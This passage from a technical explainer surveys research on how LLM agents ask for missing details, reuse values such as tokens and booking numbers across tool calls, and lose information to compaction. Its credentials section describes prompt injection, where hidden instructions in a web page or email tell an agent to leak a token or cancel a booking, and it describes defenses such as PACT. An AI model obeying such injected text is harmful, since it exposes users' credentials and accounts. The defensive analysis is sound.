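On the programming tasks, pass rates fell from 67–85% to below 10%. The GPT models rarely asked questions and went ahead on wrong assumptions. Gemini asked broader questions that often missed the key issue. Claude sometimes recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

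These drops are larger than a typical user would see. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking, and a model had to resolve every gap to pass. A model that finds 61% of the gaps will often miss at least one in a task that has four. The results still show that models able to do the work often fail to notice missing information.

Asking every question at the start wouldn't have solved the problem. When Claude Opus 4.6 saw only the task description and couldn't explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

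### How long a question can wait

A model that keeps working before it asks may find the value itself, but it may also waste work or do something it can't undo. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this with a simple bound. Let V(t) be the value of an answer at time t, and C(t) the share of actions so far that depended on the missing information. Then

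```
V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))
```

If half of the model's actions have already relied on a wrong date, supplying the correct date helps at most half as much as it would have at the start.

To measure the effect, Gulati and colleagues removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at fixed points during the run, whether or not the model had asked. The clearest results came from MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks with real tools. The figures are the shares of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

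| When the model received the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

A missing goal means the model doesn't know what to produce, for example whether the user wants to book a flight or only compare prices. A missing input is closer to an empty slot. The model needs to know the goal almost immediately, but an input loses less of its value when it is supplied late, perhaps because models can find some inputs on their own.

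The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that a model does worse with an answer after the midpoint than with no answer. The paper's figures support this in only a few cases. The 25% at the bottom of the input column represents about two fewer cases than the 33% without any answer. On programming tasks, late information about goals, inputs and constraints always gave better results than none.

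In a separate test, three models could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in more sessions than Claude but completed fewer, 3% compared with 11%. However, the tasks were hard even with full information, and the models differ in many other ways.

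### Looking before asking

Newer models are much more careful when a search result contains a warning sign. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave models requests such as to cancel the reservation of a named passenger, and varied what the search revealed about a second reservation under the same name. They compared 36 earlier models with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. The table gives the share of runs in which a model went ahead with the action:

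| Matching reservations | What the search returned | Earlier models | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | That reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | Both reservations | 20% | 0% |
| Two | One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | One reservation and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | One reservation and no warning | 79% | 93–100% |

When the search returned a count of two, the newest models always opened the second reservation and canceled neither. Most earlier models could report the count when Zhao and colleagues asked separately, but many still didn't use it and canceled the reservation they had already seen.

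In the last row, even the newest models canceled one of two matching reservations. If every available lookup returns the same result for one reservation as for two, a model can't hold back from canceling more often when there are two. The developer has to change the lookup so that it lists or counts all matches. A vague note is a poor substitute, because it made the newest models hold back even when only one reservation existed.

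A wrong guess also does less harm if the action is reversible and the model tells the user about its doubt, so that the user knows there may be something to undo. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier models a function to undo the action. Models that had previously held back now acted more often, but 11 of the 12 that acted mentioned the problem in no more than half of the runs where they acted.

### What shifts the balance

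Training can make a model ask for missing values more often, but it may also make the model less likely to call a function when it should. Ross and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary function-calling data, then tried two ways of adding examples from When2Call. The model either imitated correct responses or learned from pairs of a better and a worse response, a method called preference training.

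| Training | Invented a value when one was missing | Asked when nothing was missing | Called when a call was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 69% | 1.5% | 97% |
| With imitation | 27% | 10% | 88% |
| With preference training | 24% | 11% | 77% |

Both methods cut invented values by more than half, but they also caused more needless questions and missed calls. Ross and colleagues favor preference training because the model's score on ordinary calls from BFCL stayed at about 62%, while imitation lowered it to 57.5%. On their own test, however, the preference-trained model missed more calls. Their multiple-choice method sometimes underrates models trained on its phrasing, so it is hard to say which result is closer to real use.

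Trinh and colleagues avoided part of this conflict by training Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that matched a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a bonus at the end for the share of gaps found. Recall, precision and pass rates rose on new tasks. Training on database tasks also improved questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of likely gaps.

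Instructions are easier to add but less selective. Zhao and colleagues added a line to the prompt that limited the model to actions the user's words authorized. With this line, the earlier models went ahead in 9% of runs, down from 54%, when the search returned one reservation and a count of two. But for most of them, the line also cut justified actions by more than 20 percentage points. More specific guidance may work better. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports gains of 33 points on incomplete coding tasks and 14 on incomplete math problems when models used guidelines on what a complete request for each type of task should contain.

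More reasoning can make a model better both at holding back when two reservations match a request and at acting when only one does. gpt-oss-120b opened the second reservation in under 10% of runs at low reasoning effort and in over 90% at high effort. At high effort, it canceled in under 5% of the runs with two matches and acted in almost every run with one.

How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on the harness. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses on 48 tasks, with parts of the instructions missing or ambiguous. The frequency of clarification requests varied more between harnesses than between models, so a developer who wants more or fewer questions may get further by changing the harness than by switching models.

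Questions helped least when the missing information was a rule, such as a ban on opening a certain file. A missing value can stop a call, but an agent can finish a task without learning that it broke a rule. Without clear rules, agents finished almost as many tasks as before, but the share of runs in which they followed the rules fell by 73 percentage points. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would have led to many more completed tasks but prevented few of these violations.

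## How does a value given earlier, such as an access token, reach a later call?

A value that a user gives or a function returns becomes part of the context. To use it in a later call, the model has to find it there and write it out again, character for character, in the right argument.

### The travel example over four turns

Suppose the Lisbon user spreads the work over four turns: logging in, booking, asking which currency Norway uses, and canceling. When the model has to write the call to cancel_booking, the context contains 14 items:

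| Item | Turn | Content | Values in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | The instructions and the four schemas | |
| 2 | 1 | The user's request to log in | username, password |
| 3 | 1 | The call to log_in | username, password |
| 4 | 1 | The result of log_in | tk_9f27c1 |
| 5 | 1 | The model's confirmation | |
| 6 | 2 | The user's booking request | Lisbon, Oslo, 14 March, card_2 |
| 7 | 2 | The call to find_flight | Lisbon, Oslo, 14 March |
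| 8 | 2 | The result of find_flight | fl_198, fl_204, fl_260 |
| 9 | 2 | The call to book_flight | tk_9f27c1, fl_204, card_2 |
| 10 | 2 | The result of book_flight | bk_5521 |
| 11 | 2 | The model's confirmation | perhaps bk_5521 |
| 12 | 3 | The user's question about the currency | |
| 13 | 3 | The model's answer | |
| 14 | 4 | The user's request to cancel | |

Each call draws on a different part of this list:

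| Call | Context before it | Where its values stand |
|---|---|---|
| log_in | Items 1–2 | Username and password in item 2 |
| find_flight | Items 1–6 | Cities and date in item 6 |
| book_flight | Items 1–8 | Token in item 4, flight in item 8, card in item 6 |
| cancel_booking | Items 1–14 | Token in items 4 and 9, booking number in item 10 and perhaps item 11 |

The token appears twice because the model repeated it when it called book_flight. The second copy is useful if the harness later deletes the first. But if the model had miscopied the token in item 9, the context would contain two versions, one of them wrong.

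The values in these calls come from the user or from a function. Two other origins are possible:

| Origin | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The user stated it | card_2 | Copy it from an ordinary sentence |
| A function returned it | bk_5521 | Find the right field in a result and copy it |
| The model derived it | The return date, when the user wants to fly back "a week later" | Work it out, then keep to the same answer |
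| Outside memory holds it | A frequent-flyer number from last year | Call a function that looks it up, then copy it |

A value the model derives isn't in the context until the model writes it down. If the value appears only in the model's reasoning and the harness discards that reasoning, the model has to derive it again and may get a different answer. To use a value stored in outside memory, the model must first detect that there is something to look up.

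### Copying and binding

Models copy by means of attention, which lets each position in a text draw on earlier ones. At the point where the next token will go, the model computes a query, a list of numbers that it compares with a similar list, called a key, at every earlier position. The better the match, the more weight that position gets:

```
weight of position i = exp(s_i) / (sum of exp(s_j) over all positions j)

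s_i = how well the key at position i matches the query
```

The model then combines information from all the positions in proportion to their weights. Many components, called attention heads, do this in parallel, and some, such as induction heads, specialize in copying. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a text that contains the name "John Smith". When "John" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "John" and makes "Smith" more likely. Similarly, once the model has written "tk_9f", such a head can find the earlier "tk_9f" and make "27" more likely.

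The formula also shows why length and similarity cause different problems. In this invented example, a single head looks for the access token, and all unrelated positions have a score of 0:

| Score of the right position | Unrelated positions | A similar identifier | Weight on the right position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | None | 75% |
| 8 | 80,000 | None | 4% |
| 15 | 80,000 | None | 98% |
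| 15 | 80,000 | One, with a score of 14 | 72% |

A longer context greatly reduces the attention weight on a weak match but hardly affects a strong one. A similar value elsewhere in the context takes weight even from a strong match. Real models combine many attention heads over many layers, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict error rates.

The model has to choose the right string as well as copy it correctly. A user with two bookings has two valid booking numbers, and the model has to connect each number with its flight. Researchers call this binding.

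Bogdan and Lindsey studied binding inside Qwen3-32B, an open model. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters. Each character's description was four sentences long and implied one trait, such as bravery. They trained simple classifiers to read the traits from the model's internal activity. While the model processed one character's description, the classifiers could identify that character's trait almost perfectly, and they did well on the previous character's trait too. Accuracy fell for characters further back, except for the first one in the list.

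The model represented the current and previous characters in largely separate patterns of internal activity, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. (These slots are unrelated to a function's arguments.) To find out what each slot does, they replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a prompt that contained different facts. When the model had to name the tall character, changing the activity at that character's words changed the answer, but changing the copy in the prior-entity slot at the next character's words had no effect. The model used that copy only to relate neighboring characters, for example to work out who came after Alice.

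When the model looked up a single fact, it went back to where the text had stated it. If tool calls work the same way, the model has to go back to item 10 to find the booking number, even though later items may carry traces of it.

In another version, where the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, the same two slots appeared. An additional slot represented earlier characters described by the current speaker, so it held the user's characters during the user's turns and the assistant's during the assistant's turns. The model had no fixed "user slot". Information from the user lasted slightly longer than information from the assistant, and the additional slots varied between model families.

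Binding is much harder when a sentence connects two people to the same word in different ways, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food." After two such sentences, Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance at recalling who prepared what, and much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 often got it wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded. When each fact had its own sentence, most models were nearly perfect.

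None of these experiments involved a function call. The classifiers detected general traits, not exact strings such as bk_5521, and no function results appeared between the speakers' turns. Bogdan and Lindsey also left out step-by-step reasoning, which lets a model restate an old fact just before using it. The study therefore offers a plausible account of how models find a value, but it can't show how often they pass the wrong one to a function.

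### How accurately models copy

Over short distances, models copy values almost perfectly. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave five open models chains of up to eight calls. At each step, the model had to choose the next function by a rule and pass it a number from the previous step. When everything earlier in the chain was correct, the models made 389 errors, all of which were wrong choices of function and none a miscopied number. This was an easy test of copying, because the number was always only one step back.

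Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tried something far harder. They had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a fixed procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code, through 196 calls in sequence. The functions did the arithmetic. The model only had to pass four large numbers from call to call, but a single wrong digit would spoil the final code. If a model makes each call correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of getting through n calls is

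```
p^n
```

At 99% per call, that gives only a 14% chance of completing 196 calls.

On one hosting service, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes (62%) were correct, which corresponds to a success rate of about 99.75% per call. Another 71 runs on the same service produced no code, because the model got stuck in a loop or stopped early, or because Pai and Xian aborted the run during development. Counting those runs as failures would lower the share of successful runs from 62% to 20%.

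In the runs with a wrong code, the model gave a wrong number to functions that worked correctly. This happened most often after the point in each round where the four numbers change places. The model then has every digit it needs and must put each number under the right name, so the mistakes look more like binding errors than copying errors.

Keeping the model's reasoning in the context made the biggest difference. When the harness removed it after each step, the success rate fell sharply. Moving the same words into the model's ordinary messages didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. At least for this model, then, it matters that developers send the reasoning back, as providers request.

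### Similar values and expired ones

In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) tested how models choose between values that would all fit. They generated functions with meaningless names that each took certain types of value and returned another type. The model had to work out which results to pass to which functions to reach a target value. Some tasks also included irrelevant functions, which lowered performance most when they shared types with the useful ones, so that their values looked suitable.

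In one failure, GPT-5 obtained the right value in its fifth call but used a value from an irrelevant function in its ninth. Across seven models, 18–33% of errors were wrong values of this kind. In another 67–81%, the model skipped a step needed to obtain the value and filled the argument with something else. These models date from 2025, and the functions' meaningless names removed clues that real ones provide, such as an argument name like booking_id that indicates what kind of value to look for.

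An expired access token creates a similar choice. The context doesn't change when a token expires, so tk_9f27c1 looks as valid in turn 4 as it did in turn 1. The first sign of the expiry is an error from the service. The model can then call log_in again if the username and password are still in the context. After that, the context contains two tokens of the same form, and the older one appears more often. The model has to choose between them by recency and the error message, because nothing in the strings shows which one is valid.

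### Long conversations

Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025), in *LongFuncEval*, put a useful detail, such as an office location, at the start of a conversation and later asked for something that depended on it. In half of the conversations the user had stated the detail, and in the other half a function had returned it. They then lengthened the conversations from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. The table gives the share of correct calls:

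| Model | User stated it, 10,000 tokens | User stated it, 80,000 | Function returned it, 10,000 tokens | Function returned it, 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96% | 99% | 38% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40% | 10% | 23% | 2% |
| BitAgent-8B | 49% | 28% | 87% | 32% |
| ToolACE-8B | 24% | 10% | 91% | 29% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 15% | 5% | 82% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 24% | 22% | 10% |

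The models usually did worse in longer conversations, and all six did worse at reusing a function's result. But where the value came from often mattered as much as length. Llama-3.1-70B almost always reused values from the user but usually failed to reuse values returned by a function. ToolACE-8B, a model trained for function calling, showed the opposite pattern. A score of 24% at the shortest length suggests that the model had trouble with the task itself, even without a long conversation.

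A long function result can also lower accuracy on its own. When Kate and colleagues increased the length of a single result from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about it fell from 69% to 64%, while Mistral Large's fell from 72% to 6%.

For *ToolHaystack*, Kwak, Kim and colleagues (2025) built conversations that averaged 32 turns, with unrelated tasks between the needed detail and the call. They compared these with short conversations that involved the same final functions:

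| Model | Short conversation | Long, one detail to recall | Long, several details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 63% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65% | 53% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 48% | 58% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74% | 45% | 54% |
| ToolACE-2-8B | 70% | 24% | 17% |
| watt-tool-8B | 63% | 15% | 6% |

The last two models, both specially trained for function calling, did about as well as the general models in short conversations but much worse in long ones. Kwak and colleagues suggest that such training doesn't carry over to conversations unlike the training examples.

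Distance alone doesn't explain the losses. When the detail was in the most recent task, commercial models made 94% of calls correctly. With one task in between, they made 42% correctly, but with three they made 75%, and with five 56%. These figures vary so much that they probably rest on few cases. The number of unrelated tasks had a steadier effect. As it rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 56% to 32%. In the travel example, one question about Norway's currency should do little harm, but twenty other bookings might do a lot.

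All these models are at least a year and a half old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The experiments are still useful because they separate the effects of length, origin and competing material.

### Truncation and summaries

Even a model that copies perfectly can't use a value that the harness has removed from the context. When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the harness has to shorten it, which developers call compaction. One method is to delete the oldest material. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a harness that does this by removing each call together with its result, so that no result is left without its call. In the travel example, this harness would remove the login first, along with the access token.

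A harness can also clear old function results and keep the rest, which *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes as a popular choice. The token would remain, because the model's call to book_flight in item 9 repeats it. The booking number would remain only if the model had mentioned it to the user in item 11.

By default, the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI prompt a model to summarize the conversation, then replace the original with the summary. Exact values are easily lost this way. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) explains that summaries drop specific numbers and exceptions first and keep the general picture. "The user booked a flight to Oslo" is a good summary for a human reader, but it lacks the exact value that a call to cancel_booking needs.

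*KVMem* (2026) puts the underlying problem in general terms. Let H1 and H2 be two different histories, and let C be the method of compaction. Because C discards information, there can be cases where

```
H1 ≠ H2   but   C(H1) = C(H2)
```

For example, H1 might contain booking number bk_5521 and H2 bk_5527. If both become "The user booked a flight to Oslo", the model cannot recover the number from the summary. The harness could avoid this only by correctly predicting which details the user will need.

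Repeated summarizing makes a detail more likely to be lost, because each new summary draws on the previous one. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping a given detail, the chance of it surviving ten summaries would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. Codex warns users that several compactions can make the model less accurate (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026).

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, measured the cost on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks in simulated apps. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 168 tasks and kept the context window small on purpose, so that the harness had to shorten the history during a task:

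| Treatment of the history | All tasks | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 84.1% | 97.7% | 69.8% | 12.1 |
| Delete the oldest part | 53.2% | 95.9% | 18.5% | 30.0 |
| Summarize | 76.8% | 95.9% | 57.1% | 18.6 |

Deletion barely affected easy tasks but caused most of the hard ones to fail. The number of steps more than doubled, possibly because the model kept repeating work whose results had been deleted. Summaries recovered most of the loss.

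Lost identifiers may not have been the main problem with the summaries. The instruction that Min and Chen used asks for a section of exact identifiers, and that section held more than half of all the entries in the summaries they analyzed. Only 3.4% of its entries had no source in the earlier record, compared with 67.7% of entries about work still to do. These percentages don't measure how many identifiers the summaries left out.

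Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure, and in 29 of them the agent was following a specific entry in the summary. In one task, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to leave out meditation, so the agent deleted the meditation line instead of changing the answer to no, even though the original instruction was still in the context.

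External memory keeps earlier details from being lost permanently. *You don't need long context* (2026) proposes that the harness record every message and give the model a function for reading selected parts of the record. The model can then always recover the booking number, as long as it calls that function.

### Credentials inside and outside the context

The travel assistant's model handles the access token itself, as models do in the benchmarks API-Bank and AppWorld. Many deployed systems instead keep the token out of the model's reach. The developer removes the token argument from the schema, so that the model writes only this:

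```json
{
  "name": "cancel_booking",
  "arguments": { "booking_id": "bk_5521" }
}
```

The harness, which has stored the token separately, adds it before forwarding the call to the airline.

This design is more reliable for the token because an ordinary program retrieves it. The program doesn't confuse two similar strings, keeps the token when it shortens the conversation, and can renew an expired token without involving the model. The model still has to choose the booking number, because which booking the user means depends on the conversation.

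The difference in exposure is larger. The four-turn example takes eight requests to the model: two for the login, three for the booking, one for the question about the currency and two for the cancellation. If the model handles the login, the password is in all eight requests and the token in seven, although only two calls need the token. Both may also end up in logs and summaries. Through prompt injection, an attacker could also hide instructions in a web page or an email that the agent reads, telling the model to send them the token. The model can only do this if it has received the token.

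The model can still misuse the access that the token gives. If hidden instructions cause it to cancel bk_5521, the harness will add a valid token to that call, as it would to any other.

| | The model carries the token | The harness adds the token |
|---|---|---|
| Copying errors | Possible | None for the token |
| Compaction | Can remove the token | Doesn't affect it |
| Expired token | The model must notice and log in again | The harness can renew it |
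| Risk of leaking it | Every later request contains it | The model has nothing to leak |
| Wrong booking | Possible | Possible |

When a user has several accounts, such as one for work and one for private travel, the harness can give the model a name for each, such as "work_account", and replace it with the real token when it sends the call. The model still has to choose the right name for each request, and a mistake could charge the wrong account. But the name is useless to an outsider, and a meaningful name is easier to choose correctly than a random string.

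The November 2025 rules of the Model Context Protocol keep secrets away from the model in a similar way. When a web-based server requires authorization, the program that connects to it sends the access token in a header of each request, separate from the arguments the model writes. A server can also have the harness show the user a form partway through a task, but it must not use the form to request passwords, access tokens or payment credentials. For those, it must direct the user to a web page, so that the secret goes straight to the service.

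A benchmark that requires the model to pass tokens to later calls includes a source of failure that many real applications have removed. I have found no experiment that runs the same tasks with and without this requirement, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty of AppWorld, for instance, comes from handling tokens.

### Recording where each value came from

A harness can check arguments more closely if it knows their origins. For the call to cancel_booking in which the model carries the token, the record might look like this:

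| Argument | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| token | tk_9f27c1 | Result of log_in, item 4 |
| booking_id | bk_5521 | Result of book_flight, item 10 |

This is argument-level provenance. If the model had written bk_5512 by mistake, the harness would find no origin for it and could stop the call, even though the schema accepts any string.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to defend against prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to a colleague. The page should determine the text of the email but must not determine the recipient. A rule for the whole call can't treat the text and the recipient differently, so it either blocks the task or lets an attacker redirect the email.

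Their system, PACT, assigns each argument a role, such as "target" for a recipient, "credential" for a token or "content" for the text of a message. Each value carries a list of its origins and a level of trust. From highest to lowest, the levels are trusted constants, the user, function results and external content. When the model combines two values, PACT merges their records:

```
origins(a combined with b) = origins(a) ∪ origins(b)
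trust(a combined with b)   = min(trust(a), trust(b))
```

In Google's taxi example, the 10 AM pickup time combines the user's "two hours before departure" with a departure time that a function returned. Its record would therefore list both origins, and it would have the trust level of a function result. Before each call, PACT checks that every argument is trusted enough for its role and has no forbidden origin.

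With perfect records of where each value came from, PACT blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate task in Fan and colleagues' small diagnostic tests. Real agents don't supply such records, so PACT has to infer each value's origin. It first looks for exact matches in earlier text, then applies rules, and uses a language model for the remaining cases. On 20 real MCP tools, it identified origins correctly 77.4% of the time. At that rate, if errors were independent, it would get all three arguments of book_flight right in only 46% of calls. When the origin is unclear, PACT assumes the less trusted one, which maintains security but blocks legitimate work. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under attack, PACT stopped all attacks with the three strongest models, but the agents completed only 38–46% of their tasks. That was 8 to 16 percentage points more than with CaMeL, an earlier defense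 that was equally secure.

Exact matching should work well for tokens and booking numbers, which the model has to copy unchanged. Derived values are harder to match, because a value such as "10 AM" may not appear anywhere earlier.

A value can also come from the right function and still be the wrong one to use. If the user has two bookings, both booking numbers came from book_flight, so a check of origins will accept either. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between what influenced a decision and what justified it. A function result can lead an agent to act without being a good reason for the action. They reviewed 71 works and found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from sources to actions.

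Min and Chen applied the same idea to summaries. After each compaction, a second model checked whether every entry had a source in a function result or the previous summary, and the harness deleted entries that had none. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate on AppWorld rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, and the share of tasks it completed in all three runs rose from 64.3% to 73.2%. Yet entries with a source were correct only slightly more often than entries without one (92.2% against 90.6%). The gain may have come from removing invented plans, which can do more damage than an ordinary factual error.

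Each of these tasks was a single instruction that stayed in the context throughout. In a conversation of several turns, a detail such as card_2 might appear only in an earlier user message that the harness has since summarized. The check would then have to accept the user's messages as a source too, or it could delete details the user had supplied. Min and Chen haven't tested that case.

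## Do models keep track of details that users reveal and change over several turns?

Users often give an assistant a request in pieces and change parts of it later, as when the user moved the Oslo flight from 14 to 15 March. By the last message, the context contains every value the model needs, but the values are spread across several messages and one of the dates no longer applies.

### One request in several messages

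Much of the research on this problem starts from one experiment. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took complete requests from existing benchmarks and split each into short messages, which they call shards. The first shard gives the overall goal and each later one adds a detail. One request asks for 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5 on Spotify. In pieces, it goes like this:

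1. The user wants a 35-minute playlist.
2. It should include Taylor Swift.
3. It should also include Maroon 5.
4. The user prefers Taylor Swift and wants 20 minutes of her songs.
5. That leaves 15 minutes for Maroon 5.

GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the model's last reply. The tested model could answer or ask a question at any point, but it wasn't told that more details were coming. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user ran out of shards. A model therefore had up to five attempts at the playlist, but only one when it received the whole request at once.

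Laban and colleagues tested fifteen models on about 100 requests for each of six kinds of task, running each request ten times. Scores fell by 39% on average when the details arrived one at a time. This is a relative drop, so a model that started at 90% would end at about 55%. To check whether splitting the requests caused the drop, they also put all the reworded details in a single message as a list. Models then kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The paper first appeared in May 2025, and Microsoft's page for the experiment's code, *Lost in Conversation*, lists a best paper award from ICLR 2026.

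The function-calling task, named "Actions", used 105 requests from BFCL that each need several calls. No function ran. A program only compared the model's calls with a reference answer, so the task tests whether the model puts the right values into the right calls. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Whole request | Shards in one message | One shard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
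| Command A | 98.5 | 98.4 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0 | 97.0 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 97.1 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| o3 | 89.8 | 91.5 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4 | 96.0 | 33.3 |
| Average of all 15 models | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never failed when they had the whole request, but their scores fell more than those of any other model in the table when the request came in pieces. Claude's score fell much less on programming, from 78% to 66%. Strict scoring may explain part of the difference, since a single call left over from an earlier guess can make the whole answer wrong.

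Newer models have the same problem. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the shards in a natural order. On the function-calling task, GPT-5.2 fell from 90% to 36% and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking from 92% to 42%.

The loss occurs when a new message changes what the earlier answer should have been, so it doesn't affect every long conversation. When Laban and colleagues had two models translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, the scores hardly changed, because each message added a separate piece of work. Booking three unrelated flights in three turns is similar.

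### Lost ability and lost consistency

A lower average can mean that a model can no longer do some tasks at all, or that it now succeeds only some of the time. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues calculated two figures from the ten runs of each request:

```
aptitude      = 90th percentile of the scores
unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile
```

Their example has ten requests and an average score of 60. Two very different patterns produce that average:

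| Pattern | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six requests always succeed and four never do | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Nine requests succeed in six or seven of ten runs and one never does | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The actual results were closer to the second row. Aptitude fell by about 16% when the request came in pieces, while unreliability more than doubled. A model's good and bad runs on the same request differed by about 50 points on average.

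The definition of aptitude exaggerates this contrast on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, as in function calling. If a model goes from succeeding in all ten runs of a request to succeeding in only three, its aptitude on that request is still 100. The result does show that failures vary from run to run, so starting again often helps, but a user who is booking a flight normally has only one run.

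Splitting a request into just two shards made GPT-4o less reliable. On 31 longer requests, its unreliability was 19 points with the whole request, 49 with two shards and 71 with eight. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model nearly always picks the most probable token, cut unreliability to about 3 points on whole requests, but it stayed near 30 in conversations. One different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

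### When the request itself changes

In the shard experiment, details accumulate but the goal stays the same. Real users also change their minds. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, describe what a user wants at turn t as a function f and a set of values C. Here "function" means the task the user wants done, such as finding a restaurant, whether or not a piece of code does it. Three kinds of change can follow:

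| Change | Definition | Travel example |
|---|---|---|
| A value revealed | f and C stay the same, but the model learns more of C | "I'm flying from Lisbon." |
| A value revised | f stays the same, but a value the model already knows changes | "Make that 15 March, not 14." |
| A function switch | f changes, and values that both tasks need carry over | "Now find me a hotel there for that night." |

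When a user revises a detail, the model has to replace one value and keep the others. Switching tasks is more demanding because the model has to work out which earlier details still apply. The hotel search still needs Oslo and 15 March, but not Lisbon.

Writing such conversations by hand would require a new correct answer for each one. Tack and colleagues avoid this by building them backward from an existing test question. The last turn must leave the user wanting exactly what the original question asked. A language model then invents wrong values for the user to correct and related tasks for the user to finish first. Suppose the original question is "What does the cheapest flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 15 March cost?" A short conversation could be:

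| Turn | The user | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | asks which airlines fly to Oslo on 14 March | |
| 2 | adds that the trip starts in Lisbon | Value revealed |
| 3 | corrects the date to 15 March | Value revised |
| 4 | asks for the price of the cheapest flight | Function switch |

After turn 4, the correct answer is the same as for the original question, so the original checker can score the model's answer. Before using a conversation, Tack and colleagues had GPT 5.1 check that the invented details didn't change the correct answer.

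The main experiment applied each kind of change twice, which gives six changes over seven turns. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of correct answers to the original question, and the second is the percentage at the end of the conversation:

| Model | Mathematics | Database queries | Search | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
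| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

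The mathematics results are the clearest. They come from 200 school-level problems that the models could almost always solve, and every model lost between 16 and 22 percentage points. The other columns are based on fewer questions. There were only 50 programming tasks, so Gemini's drop from 86% to 84% is a difference of one task.

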